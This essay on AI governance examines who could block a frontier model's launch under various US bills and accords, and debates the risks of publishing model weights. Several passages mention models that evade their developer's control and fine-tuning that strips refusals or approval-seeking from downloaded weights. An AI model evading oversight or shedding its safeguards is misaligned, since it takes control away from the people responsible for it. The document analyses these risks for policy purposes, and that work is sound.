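The department lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his staff had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). No statute required such approval. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. The only formal process was a voluntary one for sharing models before release, described in ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Altman said he didn't object to extensive testing: "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

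So the United States already has some government control, in effect. The government has shown that it can stop a leading model within days, but it has no published standard for doing so, and the company has no clear way to contest the decision.

### What the American bills would let officials stop

The FRONTIER Act offers both. It grew out of a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, internal use or release on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a model that evades control, or a cyberattack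 or serious crime by a model that nobody is meaningfully supervising.

Much of the Secretary's power to block a launch depends on how "imminent" is read. The danger from a self-improving AI may be large but several steps away, as when a model helps build a successor, which helps build another, and only the third causes harm. If the harm has to be imminent, the Secretary could hardly ever stop the first step. But the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", so on a literal reading only the risk has to be present. A 2 percent chance today of a disaster in three years might then be enough. Developers' lawyers would surely argue that the harm itself must be imminent, and Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

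The Secretary could act quickly, using a provisional order that takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The developer can ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order, but the Secretary or an official the Secretary picks also decides the outcome. Until there is a final order, courts can intervene only on constitutional grounds, so a company could lose six weeks before a judge considered any other challenge. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding. Courts can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Violating an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

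Under one clause, an order against a model also covers any later model that a developer trains in substantial part on the first model's outputs or weights. This matters especially for self-improvement, because without it a company could comply by switching off the suspended model and continuing with a successor that had learned from it. However, the order might not apply if the suspended model designed the successor or wrote its training code but supplied none of its training data.

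The bill would also require the largest developers to hire a licensed independent verification organisation, which would have access to unredacted records and report at least every six months. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary. These reviewers couldn't stop a model themselves, but they would be better placed than Anthropic's and OpenAI's embedded evaluators because they would have to warn someone who could.

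In exchange, states would lose much of their role. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 among the laws the bill is meant to displace. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

Anthropic's own draft bill, which *Politico* published in October, is weaker than the FRONTIER Act. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and that no other part of the government could suspend one. Its casualty and damage thresholds resemble those in the FRONTIER Act, but the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law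 & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but also said it was weaker.

Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that a model that might kill only a few people, or help with fraud, would fall outside the bill's threshold. That is a fair complaint about the bill as a general safety law, but for self-improvement, the omission of automated AI research matters more. In June, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block deployment over four kinds of risk, including automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The list that *Politico* reported in October contains only the other three.

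Amodei's November principles are broader still. They would let the government block both releases and "internal frontier training/deployments" that present an unacceptable risk to the public, according to the passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Companies would also have to assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using one internally. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports the power to block but thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable because the science of assessing these risks is too immature to settle them.

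The November principles also include a waiting period for much more capable models, like the one Anthropic is trying out but lasting perhaps 60 to 90 days. This rule needs far less judgement because nobody would have to prove the new model dangerous first. An inspector would still have to decide whether it was significantly more capable and whether anyone had used it for the wrong kind of research.

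*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A new cabinet department would supervise the destruction of any existing superintelligence, and other advanced AI development would pause until the department had rules in place. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

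Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. But the first definition is a serious problem. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Leading models do match people at many kinds of cognitive work, and a law with prison terms of up to 20 years should define what it bans more clearly. Reason also reports that Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That ban would also need a clear definition, since AI has written code for its successors for years.

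| | Who could block | Which decisions | Standard | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | European Commission | Access to the EU market | "Necessary and appropriate" | EU courts |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Training, internal use and release | Present or impending catastrophic risk | Hearing in the department, then federal courts |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Release or use | Foreseeable, imminent risk of one of three kinds | A judge decides before any suspension |
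| Amodei's principles | Government, agency not settled | Training, internal use and release | Unacceptable risk to the public | Administrative process, not yet specified |
| Sanders-Casar bill | New federal department | Every stage | Capability for the ban; approval for other advanced systems | None in the sponsors' summary |

The proposals differ most in who bears the burden of proof. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft let a launch go ahead unless officials can show danger, while the Sanders-Casar bill keeps an advanced system off the market until officials approve it.

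Suppose a company wrongly decides to launch 10 percent of unsafe models, and an independent regulator recognises nine out of ten of those as unsafe. If the company needs approval, only 1 percent of unsafe models get through. If the regulator instead has to prove imminent danger to block a launch, and can do so for a third of the models it recognises as unsafe, 7 percent get through. But requiring approval also stops more safe models from launching. If the company and the regulator would each reject a fifth of safe models, requiring both to agree cuts launches of safe models from 80 to 64 percent.

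An emergency power is still useful once something has gone wrong. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a simpler version, in which the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown if a developer lost control of a model, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for refusing. That would help with an incident like the Hugging Face break-in if someone told the department in time. It would do little about a decision to start using a new model for research, when nothing has visibly gone wrong.

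### The White House accord

On 29 September, while Congress debated, President Trump signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the companies agreed to set up controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

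The accord covers training as well as release, which is better than many product-safety rules. But it doesn't let the auditor or the government block a launch, and the board committee's job is to see that problems get fixed, which is less power than OpenAI's committee already has. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that it isn't legally enforceable and that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting without signing. The signatories accept that Congress might eventually write the measures into law, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Even an auditor without a veto could be an improvement for Meta and xAI, which have had less outside scrutiny than Anthropic, if the companies let the auditor see enough.

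### Agreements between countries

An American law can't stop a launch in China. Amodei argued in September for coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips. In November he welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. But he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first.

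Lifland disagrees with this order of priorities. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China allows. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, which it calls Plan A. It would resume research only if the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

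Governments must be able to check any such deal without trusting each other. This is a reason to limit computing power instead of asking each developer to prove its models safe, since governments can count chips but might never agree on whether a safety argument is convincing. Lifland prefers caps on the compute that companies use for AI research to rules that block a model unless its safeguards have kept up with its abilities.

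Scher and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the AI Futures Project also names as an option. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the level at which California's law begins to apply, and monitored those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared facility, where inspectors could track the chips and check how they were being used.

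Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a group hiding a cluster just under the limit couldn't get far with current methods. Better methods would weaken this protection, because they produce a more capable model from the same amount of computing. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, and enforce the ban through means such as monitoring, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers.

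That part is much harder to verify, since a researcher can work out a good idea with only a notebook. But as AI takes over more of the research, more of it will happen in data centres. Running thirty thousand research agents takes a lot of chips, so monitoring chips could detect automated research better than human research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for the agreement.

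The official initiatives are much less specific. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. A week later, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants it to cover human control of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Neither proposal yet sets out who would inspect a data centre or what would happen to a country that refused inspection. They may still help governments agree on what they want to prevent, which has to come before any inspection.

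### Capture, speed and the pressure to approve

Companies might shape the rules to suit themselves. Axios reported in December that David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term usually means that established firms support costly rules because small competitors can't afford them. The FRONTIER Act doesn't fit that description well, because its strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

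Capture seems more likely to take the form of a weak rule that replaces stronger ones. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones. Its draft would override some state laws. In June the company wrote that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", so whether overriding those laws is justified depends on how strong the draft is. Both the draft and the FRONTIER Act have developers pay their own evaluators, though the FRONTIER Act at least requires the government to license evaluators and to revoke the licence of any that loses its independence.

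Officials can also abuse a veto. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, an opinion column, argues that the Sanders-Casar department would be open to political pressure when deciding which systems could proceed. The June shutdown shows how that might happen even without bad intentions, since the companies whose warnings led to the order included Amazon, which sells its own AI models. A government that can decide in private which warnings to act on can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes.

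The FRONTIER Act would require officials to explain their decisions. The Secretary would have to give Congress a copy of every order within three days. Neither the Secretary nor the President could use any other law to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit may be easy to avoid, though, because an administration could give a different reason, such as national security, as one did in June. Lifland admits that a government veto has "many huge problems" but thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

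People also worry that governments are too slow. Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Legislation can be slow. The FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write the main rules and developers at least a year to publish their frameworks, while Anthropic's models were already improving at about twice their earlier rate. The executive branch can act very fast, as it did in June, but that time it acted on thin evidence. A legislature could ease both problems by agreeing now on the standard and the appeal process, before officials need them urgently.

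Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for stopping the development of superintelligence, oppose allowing even a single international institute to build it carefully. In an online supplement to the book, *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, they argue that nobody has the technical ability to build superintelligence safely, just as an international team of alchemists couldn't have turned lead into gold. They also expect the institute's leaders to approve something dangerous eventually, because refusing thousands of proposals over decades, while scientists promised a cure for cancer, would take rare courage.

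Operators of the Chernobyl reactor went ahead with their disastrous test in 1986 after three earlier attempts had failed, and NASA launched the Space Shuttle *Challenger* after three delays in quick succession. Yudkowsky and Soares cite both cases and suggest, half-jokingly, that three delays is the most people can stand.

Two disasters don't establish such a limit, because they leave out all the tests and launches that people delayed several times and then completed safely or gave up. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say they are less confident about institutions than about AI. But the mechanism is plausible, and even a weak form of it would do great damage. Suppose three panel members must all approve a launch, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving an unsafe system at the first hearing. If embarrassment raises that chance to 20, 30 and then 40 percent at the next three hearings,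 the panel has almost a 10 percent chance of approving the system by the fourth, which is no better than one director deciding once. Without the added pressure, the panel's chance would be 0.4 percent.

Requiring new evidence to reopen a decision would help officials keep a launch blocked. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can summarily reject a developer's second request to lift an order if it offers nothing new, but the order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary justifies it again. An official who wanted to stop a model for two years would have to do this about eight times, while the company's financial reason to object grew. If a launch needed approval instead, the model would stay off unless the official acted, so the official wouldn't need the courage to keep renewing an order.

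### When the government wants fewer limits

These proposals all treat the government as the more cautious party, but in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company was more cautious. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and CNA reports that it banned the company from the Pentagon in February. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

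Courts have disagreed about this. In August, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, though Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

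The government has a reasonable argument. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, and most people wouldn't want a supplier to decide which lawful orders an army may carry out. But the government was acting as a customer, and customers want products to do more. The Commerce Department might judge a public chatbot independently, but it seems unlikely to block a system that the Pentagon badly wants.

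The laws don't help much here. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the EU AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. Hibbard feared this situation, in which an AI works properly for whoever controls it. Requiring both the company and the government to agree to a launch guards against this only if the company can refuse without losing its business.

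### Whether the public has agreed

Experts at a well-run regulator can estimate that a launch has a 2 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, but their expertise doesn't qualify them to decide whether that risk is acceptable. That depends on how much people value faster medical progress, how they weigh their own lives against those of future generations, and whether they want a world with superintelligent AI at all. The people who would bear the risk have the best claim to decide whether to accept it.

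The FRONTIER Act hands much of this decision to the verification organisations. It defines protection as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A firm hired by the developer would therefore weigh benefits such as cures against possible deaths. Aviation, Amodei's model for AI regulation, is stricter. The US Federal Aviation Administration expects any failure that would destroy an airliner to be rarer than about once in a billion flight hours, whatever the benefits of flying. Congress could set a similar limit for AI, although nobody can yet measure an AI system's risk nearly as well as an aircraft's.

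Polls suggest that Americans would choose caution. In a Gallup survey of about 3,100 adults in spring 2025, 80 percent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed AI development. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 adults and found that 64 percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or thought nobody should ever develop it. Gallup's survey is better evidence because Gallup has no stake in the answer, but its question was about rules in general. Neither survey asked whether people would give up something specific, such as a treatment for a relative's disease, and both are more than a year old.

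A poll doesn't establish consent, because people answer in a few seconds and nobody has to act on the result. Voters could give something closer to consent by electing a legislature that sets the acceptable risk in advance, or by voting in a referendum on whether to allow superintelligence at all. They wouldn't need to judge each model, just as passengers don't inspect aircraft. The Sanders-Casar bill comes closest to this, because elected representatives would themselves ban building a certain kind of system. But an American vote would represent about 4 percent of the people a failed launch could kill.

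## How publishing code or weights multiplies the launch decision

A board or an agency can stop a launch only if it has power over whoever would carry it out. For most leading models it has that power, because the developer controls the machines the model runs on. Publishing the code or weights lets everyone with a copy decide whether to launch, and no board, agency or electorate has power over all of them.

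### What a copy lets its holder do

When a company publishes a model's weights and the code to run them, anyone who downloads both can inspect the system without asking permission. They can read the code, run tests the company never thought of, and study what happens inside the model while it works. Many people who call for openness want this. But their copy is a working model, so they can also use it for anything else.

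The download leaves out most of the company's safeguards, including the filters, the automated monitors and the staff who can close a customer's account. Further training can remove the model's refusals. It can also change the model's goals, so that it no longer requests approval before doing something drastic. The company can forbid such training in a licence, which will deter people who worry about lawsuits.

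The stranger then has to decide whether to train the model further, let it work on AI research, offer it to customers or publish the altered version. The director used to make these decisions, but now everyone who downloaded the model makes them separately, usually with less evidence than the director had. Once the model is published, the director can't control or reverse their choices.

### The LessWrong argument of December 2010

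In December 2010, LessWrong members argued about open code in the comments on *Best career models for doing research?*, a post about how best to arrange a life of research. The comments had turned to whether anyone should trust the Singularity Institute. One participant had received private assurances that the institute would try hard not to do anything nasty, and thought nobody could hope for more. An advocate of open code replied that programmers traditionally show good faith by publishing their code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, and that private assurances were worth almost nothing by comparison. Somebody pointed out that Gollum had given Frodo private assurances too, which drew the sarcastic reply that Frodo should have copied the Ring and shared it with all of Middle-earth.

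A critic of open code argued that people who receive the source code can launch it as well as look for errors in it. If a system is nearly ready, sharing the code means that many parties, instead of one, each decide whether the safety measures are good enough. Some may change the system's goals to suit themselves before launching it. The party in the greatest hurry launches first, and its system wins. The critic would have preferred to let a few trustworthy people study the code without being able to take it away.

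The advocate answered that sharing makes it less likely that any one party will get far ahead of the rest, and that there will be a race whether or not the participants share code. In the advocate's view, the most important goal is to stop a disreputable organisation from gaining a long-lasting advantage through AI, and people can resist such an organisation better if they have the same software.

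The critic replied that openness would protect people in this way only if four things were true, and gave a probability for each:

| Condition | Probability | Does it depend on whether capability jumps suddenly? |
|---|---|---|
| AI never reaches a point where its capability suddenly explodes | 0.4 | Yes, entirely |
| Everyone has to share their code, so no bad organisation can add secret improvements to what others publish | 0.2 | Partly: with gradual progress, others have time to catch up |
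| Competing AIs keep each other in check at every stage of their development | 0.05 | Partly: a sudden jump would probably upset any balance |
| Nobody can make an AI more powerful by making its goals less stable | 0.5 | No |

The critic didn't multiply these numbers. If the four conditions were independent, the probability that all of them hold would be 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.002, or one chance in 500. They probably aren't independent, since rival AIs would find it easier to stay in balance if none of them could leap ahead. Even so, all four can't be more likely to hold than the least likely one, so the probability is at most 5 percent by the critic's estimates. Most of the pessimism therefore comes from the 0.05 for a stable balance of power, and the critic gave no argument for that figure.

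The advocate disagreed with most of this analysis. They expected some organisations to keep their code secret, and were astonished that the critic thought this only 80 percent likely. That expectation meant the condition about sharing would almost certainly fail, but it didn't contradict the advocate's claim. They had argued only that openness would spread power more evenly, not that it would make everyone safe. They also accepted that somebody might eventually win the race. In that case, they wanted the best possible conditions beforehand, and they didn't think trusting a secretive group would provide them.

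So the two were partly arguing about different claims. Openness could have a one in 500 chance of protecting everybody and still be better than the alternative. To compare them, the critic would have needed a similar estimate of the chance that the group in charge of a closed project is honest, makes no serious mistake and keeps its secrets from anyone worse. Multiplying several uncertain conditions could make the closed path look hopeless too.

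### What a fork can protect people from

The advocate also argued that the owners of open projects stay honest because users can fork the project, meaning copy the code and continue without them. Users of a closed program usually have to accept whatever its owner gives them. The advocate's example was from a few months earlier, when the developers of OpenOffice, a free office suite, feared that its new owner, Oracle, would treat users badly, so they copied the code and carried on under the name LibreOffice.

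The critic objected that open projects may be less abusive because organisations that intend to abuse their users don't publish their code. The critic also argued that forking the code doesn't stop an unethical AI that somebody else is running, because a fork gives people good software to use but doesn't protect them from other people's software.

The advocate thought good software was a defence even then, because people who have a capable AI can anticipate attacks and prepare for them, while people without one are "probably pretty screwed".

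LibreOffice shows that forking protects customers quite well, because once users had switched from OpenOffice, nothing Oracle did to it could hurt them. But a dangerous AI can hurt people who have never used it. Forking protects these bystanders only if it produces a system that can defeat or contain the dangerous one, and the history of office software gives no evidence about whether that would work.

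The critic's strongest claim, that the hastiest party wins, would be much more plausible if capability jumped suddenly. If a self-improving AI could go from roughly human ability to vastly more in a few days, a party that launched a week early might be impossible to catch, and no fork would help. If the same progress took ten years, the claim would be much too strong, because the hasty party would have a flawed system running only slightly before everyone else did, and the others could study it and respond.

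But much of the critic's case still holds if progress is gradual. More people still decide whether to launch, which raises the chance that one of them decides wrongly. They can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. If less careful systems are also more powerful, careful developers will gradually fall behind.

A sudden jump is an argument for secrecy, but it could also give a single closed developer a lead no one else could ever challenge. Both the advocate's fear of a disreputable winner and the critic's fear of a hasty one are strongest in this scenario.

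### Many people looking for errors

Hibbard had argued two years earlier that open source would let outsiders check an AI's design as well as help prevent corruption. At the time, Yudkowsky hoped to design an AI that people could prove would stay friendly to humans however much it improved itself. The AI researcher Shane Legg had argued that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky answered that he wanted to prove only that its intentions would stay friendly. Hibbard thought the problem remained, because an AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world. He argued that without a guarantee, the next best thing is for as many intelligent people as possible to examine the design. Even with a proof, publication is the best way to find mistakes in it, and outsiders can check that the actual system meets the proof's conditions.

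Hibbard also offers evidence from his own experience, which he calls anecdotal. In 1989 he released Vis5D, which he describes as the first open-source system for displaying data in three dimensions. None of his fears about releasing it came true, and the generosity of the people who joined in constantly surprised him.

Goertzel, who led the open-source AI project OpenCog, made a similar case with a colleague. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, cite the programmers' saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and think a closed project can hardly ever get the same level of criticism. (The Singularity Institute had itself sponsored OpenCog, so it wasn't always opposed to open code.)

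Outsiders might contribute more to safety than to capability. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), observes that developers can more easily fool themselves about whether their AI is safe than about what it can do, because they get more objective feedback about its abilities. Outsiders may correct developers' overly optimistic misjudgments about safety. They may also be more willing to work on safety, which benefits everyone, than on improving somebody else's product.

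These are good arguments for outside review, but people don't always check public code. In 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in open code that protected a large share of the world's websites. The flawed code had been public for about two years. Reading the code also reveals less about a modern AI than it would have about the systems Hibbard and Goertzel had in mind, since most of what a model has learned is in its weights. Having the weights helps outsiders because they can run experiments on them, but they can't find mistakes just by reading them.

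Timing is a bigger difficulty, because publication lets people start looking for errors and gives them the ability to launch on the same day. That was fine for Vis5D, where a user who hit an unreported bug got a bad picture of the weather. With a self-improving AI, someone may launch the system before someone else finds out why they shouldn't. Having many readers is therefore most useful for material that people can examine but can't launch. Bostrom thinks openness about safety techniques is unambiguously good as long as it doesn't reveal too much else, and he generally welcomes openness about a project's goals and how it is run.

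### Relying on good AIs to stop bad ones

Hibbard accepted that openness might let malicious or incompetent people build harmful AIs. He argued that benign and competent people would have to outcompete them, and that "good guy" AIs would then prevent the bad ones. He expected democratic governments to manage this because they controlled far more technological resources than anyone else and would have time to respond. He thought progress would be gradual up to human level, and that years or even decades might then pass before an intelligence explosion, because a brain needs time to learn through experience.

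He was right that the public would get to know weaker systems first and that a real political debate would follow. His reason for expecting a long pause at human level looks weak now, because developers can copy a trained model onto thousands of machines without each copy having to learn from experience separately. Companies, not governments, build the most capable systems, and the Pentagon is one of their customers.

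Goertzel and Pitt were more cautious, saying that they found open development intuitively preferable but not claiming to show that it is safer. They distrusted self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". A closed group can also fail to keep its system closed if outsiders take it by force, a member defects, or someone subverts the leadership. They weighed these concerns against the risk that terrorists would fork an open project and build something terribly destructive.

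Goertzel and Pitt took some comfort from the fact that terrorists make little use of the dangerous knowledge already in textbooks and online. People who join terrorist groups tend to lack the skill to turn published science into a working device. They admitted that nobody could say how far this protection extends. A capable AI model could weaken it by supplying much of the missing skill.

Their nine proposals were meant to make a friendly outcome more likely, without guaranteeing it. They wanted the early stages of self-improvement to happen fairly slowly and with heavy human involvement, which would require AIs with a strong built-in motive to consult others before changing themselves. They also wanted stable goals, and a community of AIs with similar ethics that could correct any member that went wrong. They advised developing advanced AI soon, before computing infrastructure grew enough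 for people who cared less about ethics to rush ahead by brute force.

An open project can build all of this into its own version, but it can't make others keep it. Goertzel and Pitt acknowledge that consulting people would slow self-improvement, so someone who copied the project and deleted the consultation would have a system that improves faster. This is a practical form of the critic's fourth condition from 2010, because if care reduces performance, an open project gives its careless imitators an advantage.

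A community of AIs is also a weaker defence than it seems. Goertzel and Pitt concede that it offers no protection if one member both improves itself dramatically and changes its ethics, although the others might still have enough resources to respond. Bostrom adds that if the AIs are copies or slight modifications of one design, they may all have the same flaw. Open development makes this more likely because different groups can build on the same code. Using different designs would reduce this risk, but it would also make it harder for the AIs to read each other's minds, which Goertzel and Pitt want them to be able to do easily.

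Even AIs that successfully check each other may not protect people. Bostrom compares hoping that they will to expecting competition among modern humans to have protected the other human-like species that once shared the planet. He describes an arrangement that might work, in which AIs with different goals compete to offer people good deals, much as companies do, but it would need a state strong enough to enforce the law on all of them.

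### Benefits now, costs later

Bostrom's paper best explains why sensible people disagree about openness: its effects change over time. He uses "openness" to mean promptly releasing source code and publishing algorithms and scientific ideas. He expects this to be mostly good in the short term, because more people can use existing methods at little cost. Openness may make inventing new methods less profitable, but researchers like working for organisations that let them publish. He worries about harmful uses of near-term AI but thinks the benefits are probably larger.

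In the long term, the main problem is that openness narrows the gap between competitors. If everyone has the same algorithms, only differences in computing power and data remain. Suppose a developer can make its AI safe only after the rest of the system works, and that the safety work takes six months. With an eight-month lead, it can stop, do the work and still be first. If publication has cut the lead to two months, it has to choose between skipping the work and letting a competitor go first, possibly one that will skip it.

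A closer race also rules out safeguards that make a system less effective. Bostrom gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer far ahead of everyone else could accept that speed while it looked for a better method, but one with close rivals probably couldn't.

However, openness makes it less likely that one group will keep the benefits of AI for itself. Bostrom quotes Elon Musk, who explained in 2015 that he and others had founded OpenAI because they thought the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". But openness can also help a small group take over. If everyone shares their ideas and the last step is a single clever insight, a handful of people could combine that insight with the shared ideas and win. If every team had to discover everything itself, large organisations would have a much bigger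 advantage. Such a small group is less likely to win today because it would also need enough computing power.

*Should AI Be Open?* objected to OpenAI's early plan to be open, but its author is now neutral about open weights, partly because he hadn't known how much training and computing power would matter. He explains in Astral Codex Ten that he and other critics had assumed AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone who had them could be a leading lab.

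If openness helps early and harms late, a project could start open and close later, but Bostrom points out that this would weaken one of the best reasons to be open. Openness can assure rivals that they will share the benefits even if they lose, which gives them less reason to cut corners. A project that can close whenever it likes can't give that assurance convincingly. It may also realise too late that it should close, because people may discover that a model is useful for AI research only after months of using it, when its weights have already been widely copied.

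The decision to publish depends on values as much as the timing of a launch does. Openness may bring the benefits of AI sooner, which matters more to someone who cares mainly about people alive today than to someone who gives future generations equal weight. These two people could disagree about what to publish even if both accepted all of Bostrom's predictions.

### The July 2026 letter and the reply

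In July 2026, the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled products from Anthropic and OpenAI. Shepard and Eastland report that a White House official accused Moonshot of distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) and that the Treasury Secretary raised the possibility of sanctions. Technology companies feared that the government would ban or restrict open-weight models.

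On 24 July, several of them published a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, although they mostly sell closed models, and that Anthropic did not. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared the letter in his first post on X, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026).

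The letter acknowledges that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that people can't easily trace or reverse modified versions, but it argues that the government still shouldn't prohibit them. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect and rehearse attacks. Closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and when many people rely on a few of them, one failure affects many people. If more people can test a model, they will find more of its weaknesses.

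Amodei replied three days later on Anthropic's website. He denied ever having wanted to ban open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones committing cyberattacks or biological attacks. But he rejected the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more.

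His example was that a capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon that could cause a pandemic, using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. Bostrom had used nearly the same example in 2017. He argued that if releasing a destructive organism becomes cheap while protecting against it stays very expensive, somebody will eventually release one, and the danger grows with the number of people who could.

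Neither document contains much evidence. The letter relies mainly on the success of open-source software, which shows that people can secure a system whose code attackers can read. But when volunteers find a hole in a program, its users can install a corrected version, and an attacker gains nothing from keeping the old one. An attacker who wants to misuse a published model can keep the original version forever, even if the developer releases a corrected one. Amodei cites Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid vaccine programme, as evidence that defence is slow. The programme produced vaccines within a year, but the virus had killed more than a million people by then. His claim about the attackers is a forecast, which he wanted developers to check by testing models before release.

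The best evidence for the letter's side is that Hugging Face had to use the open-weight model GLM to investigate the July break-in because a commercial model's guardrails got in the way. The commercial model was probably Claude Fable 5, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. At least two of the models behind the attack were closed, and that had not kept them contained.

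The episode shows that guardrails can hinder a defender in an emergency. It doesn't show that everyone needs the weights, because a company could give security teams a closed model with fewer restrictions. But the great advantage of open weights in that situation is that defenders can use them without permission. Hugging Face would have needed to get permission for the closed model before the attack, and small organisations may never get it.

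The answer may well differ between computer security and biology. A defender who uses AI to find a flaw in a program can often fix it within days, before an attacker finds it. Nobody can immunize eight billion people that fast. Suppose ten groups attempt an attack each year and each has a 5 percent chance of success, which gives one success every two years on average. If publication raises the number of groups to a hundred, but better defences cut each one's chance to 1 percent, the average doubles to one success a year despite the better defences. That increase might be acceptable for hacking, given everything else open models offer, but it would not be for pandemics.

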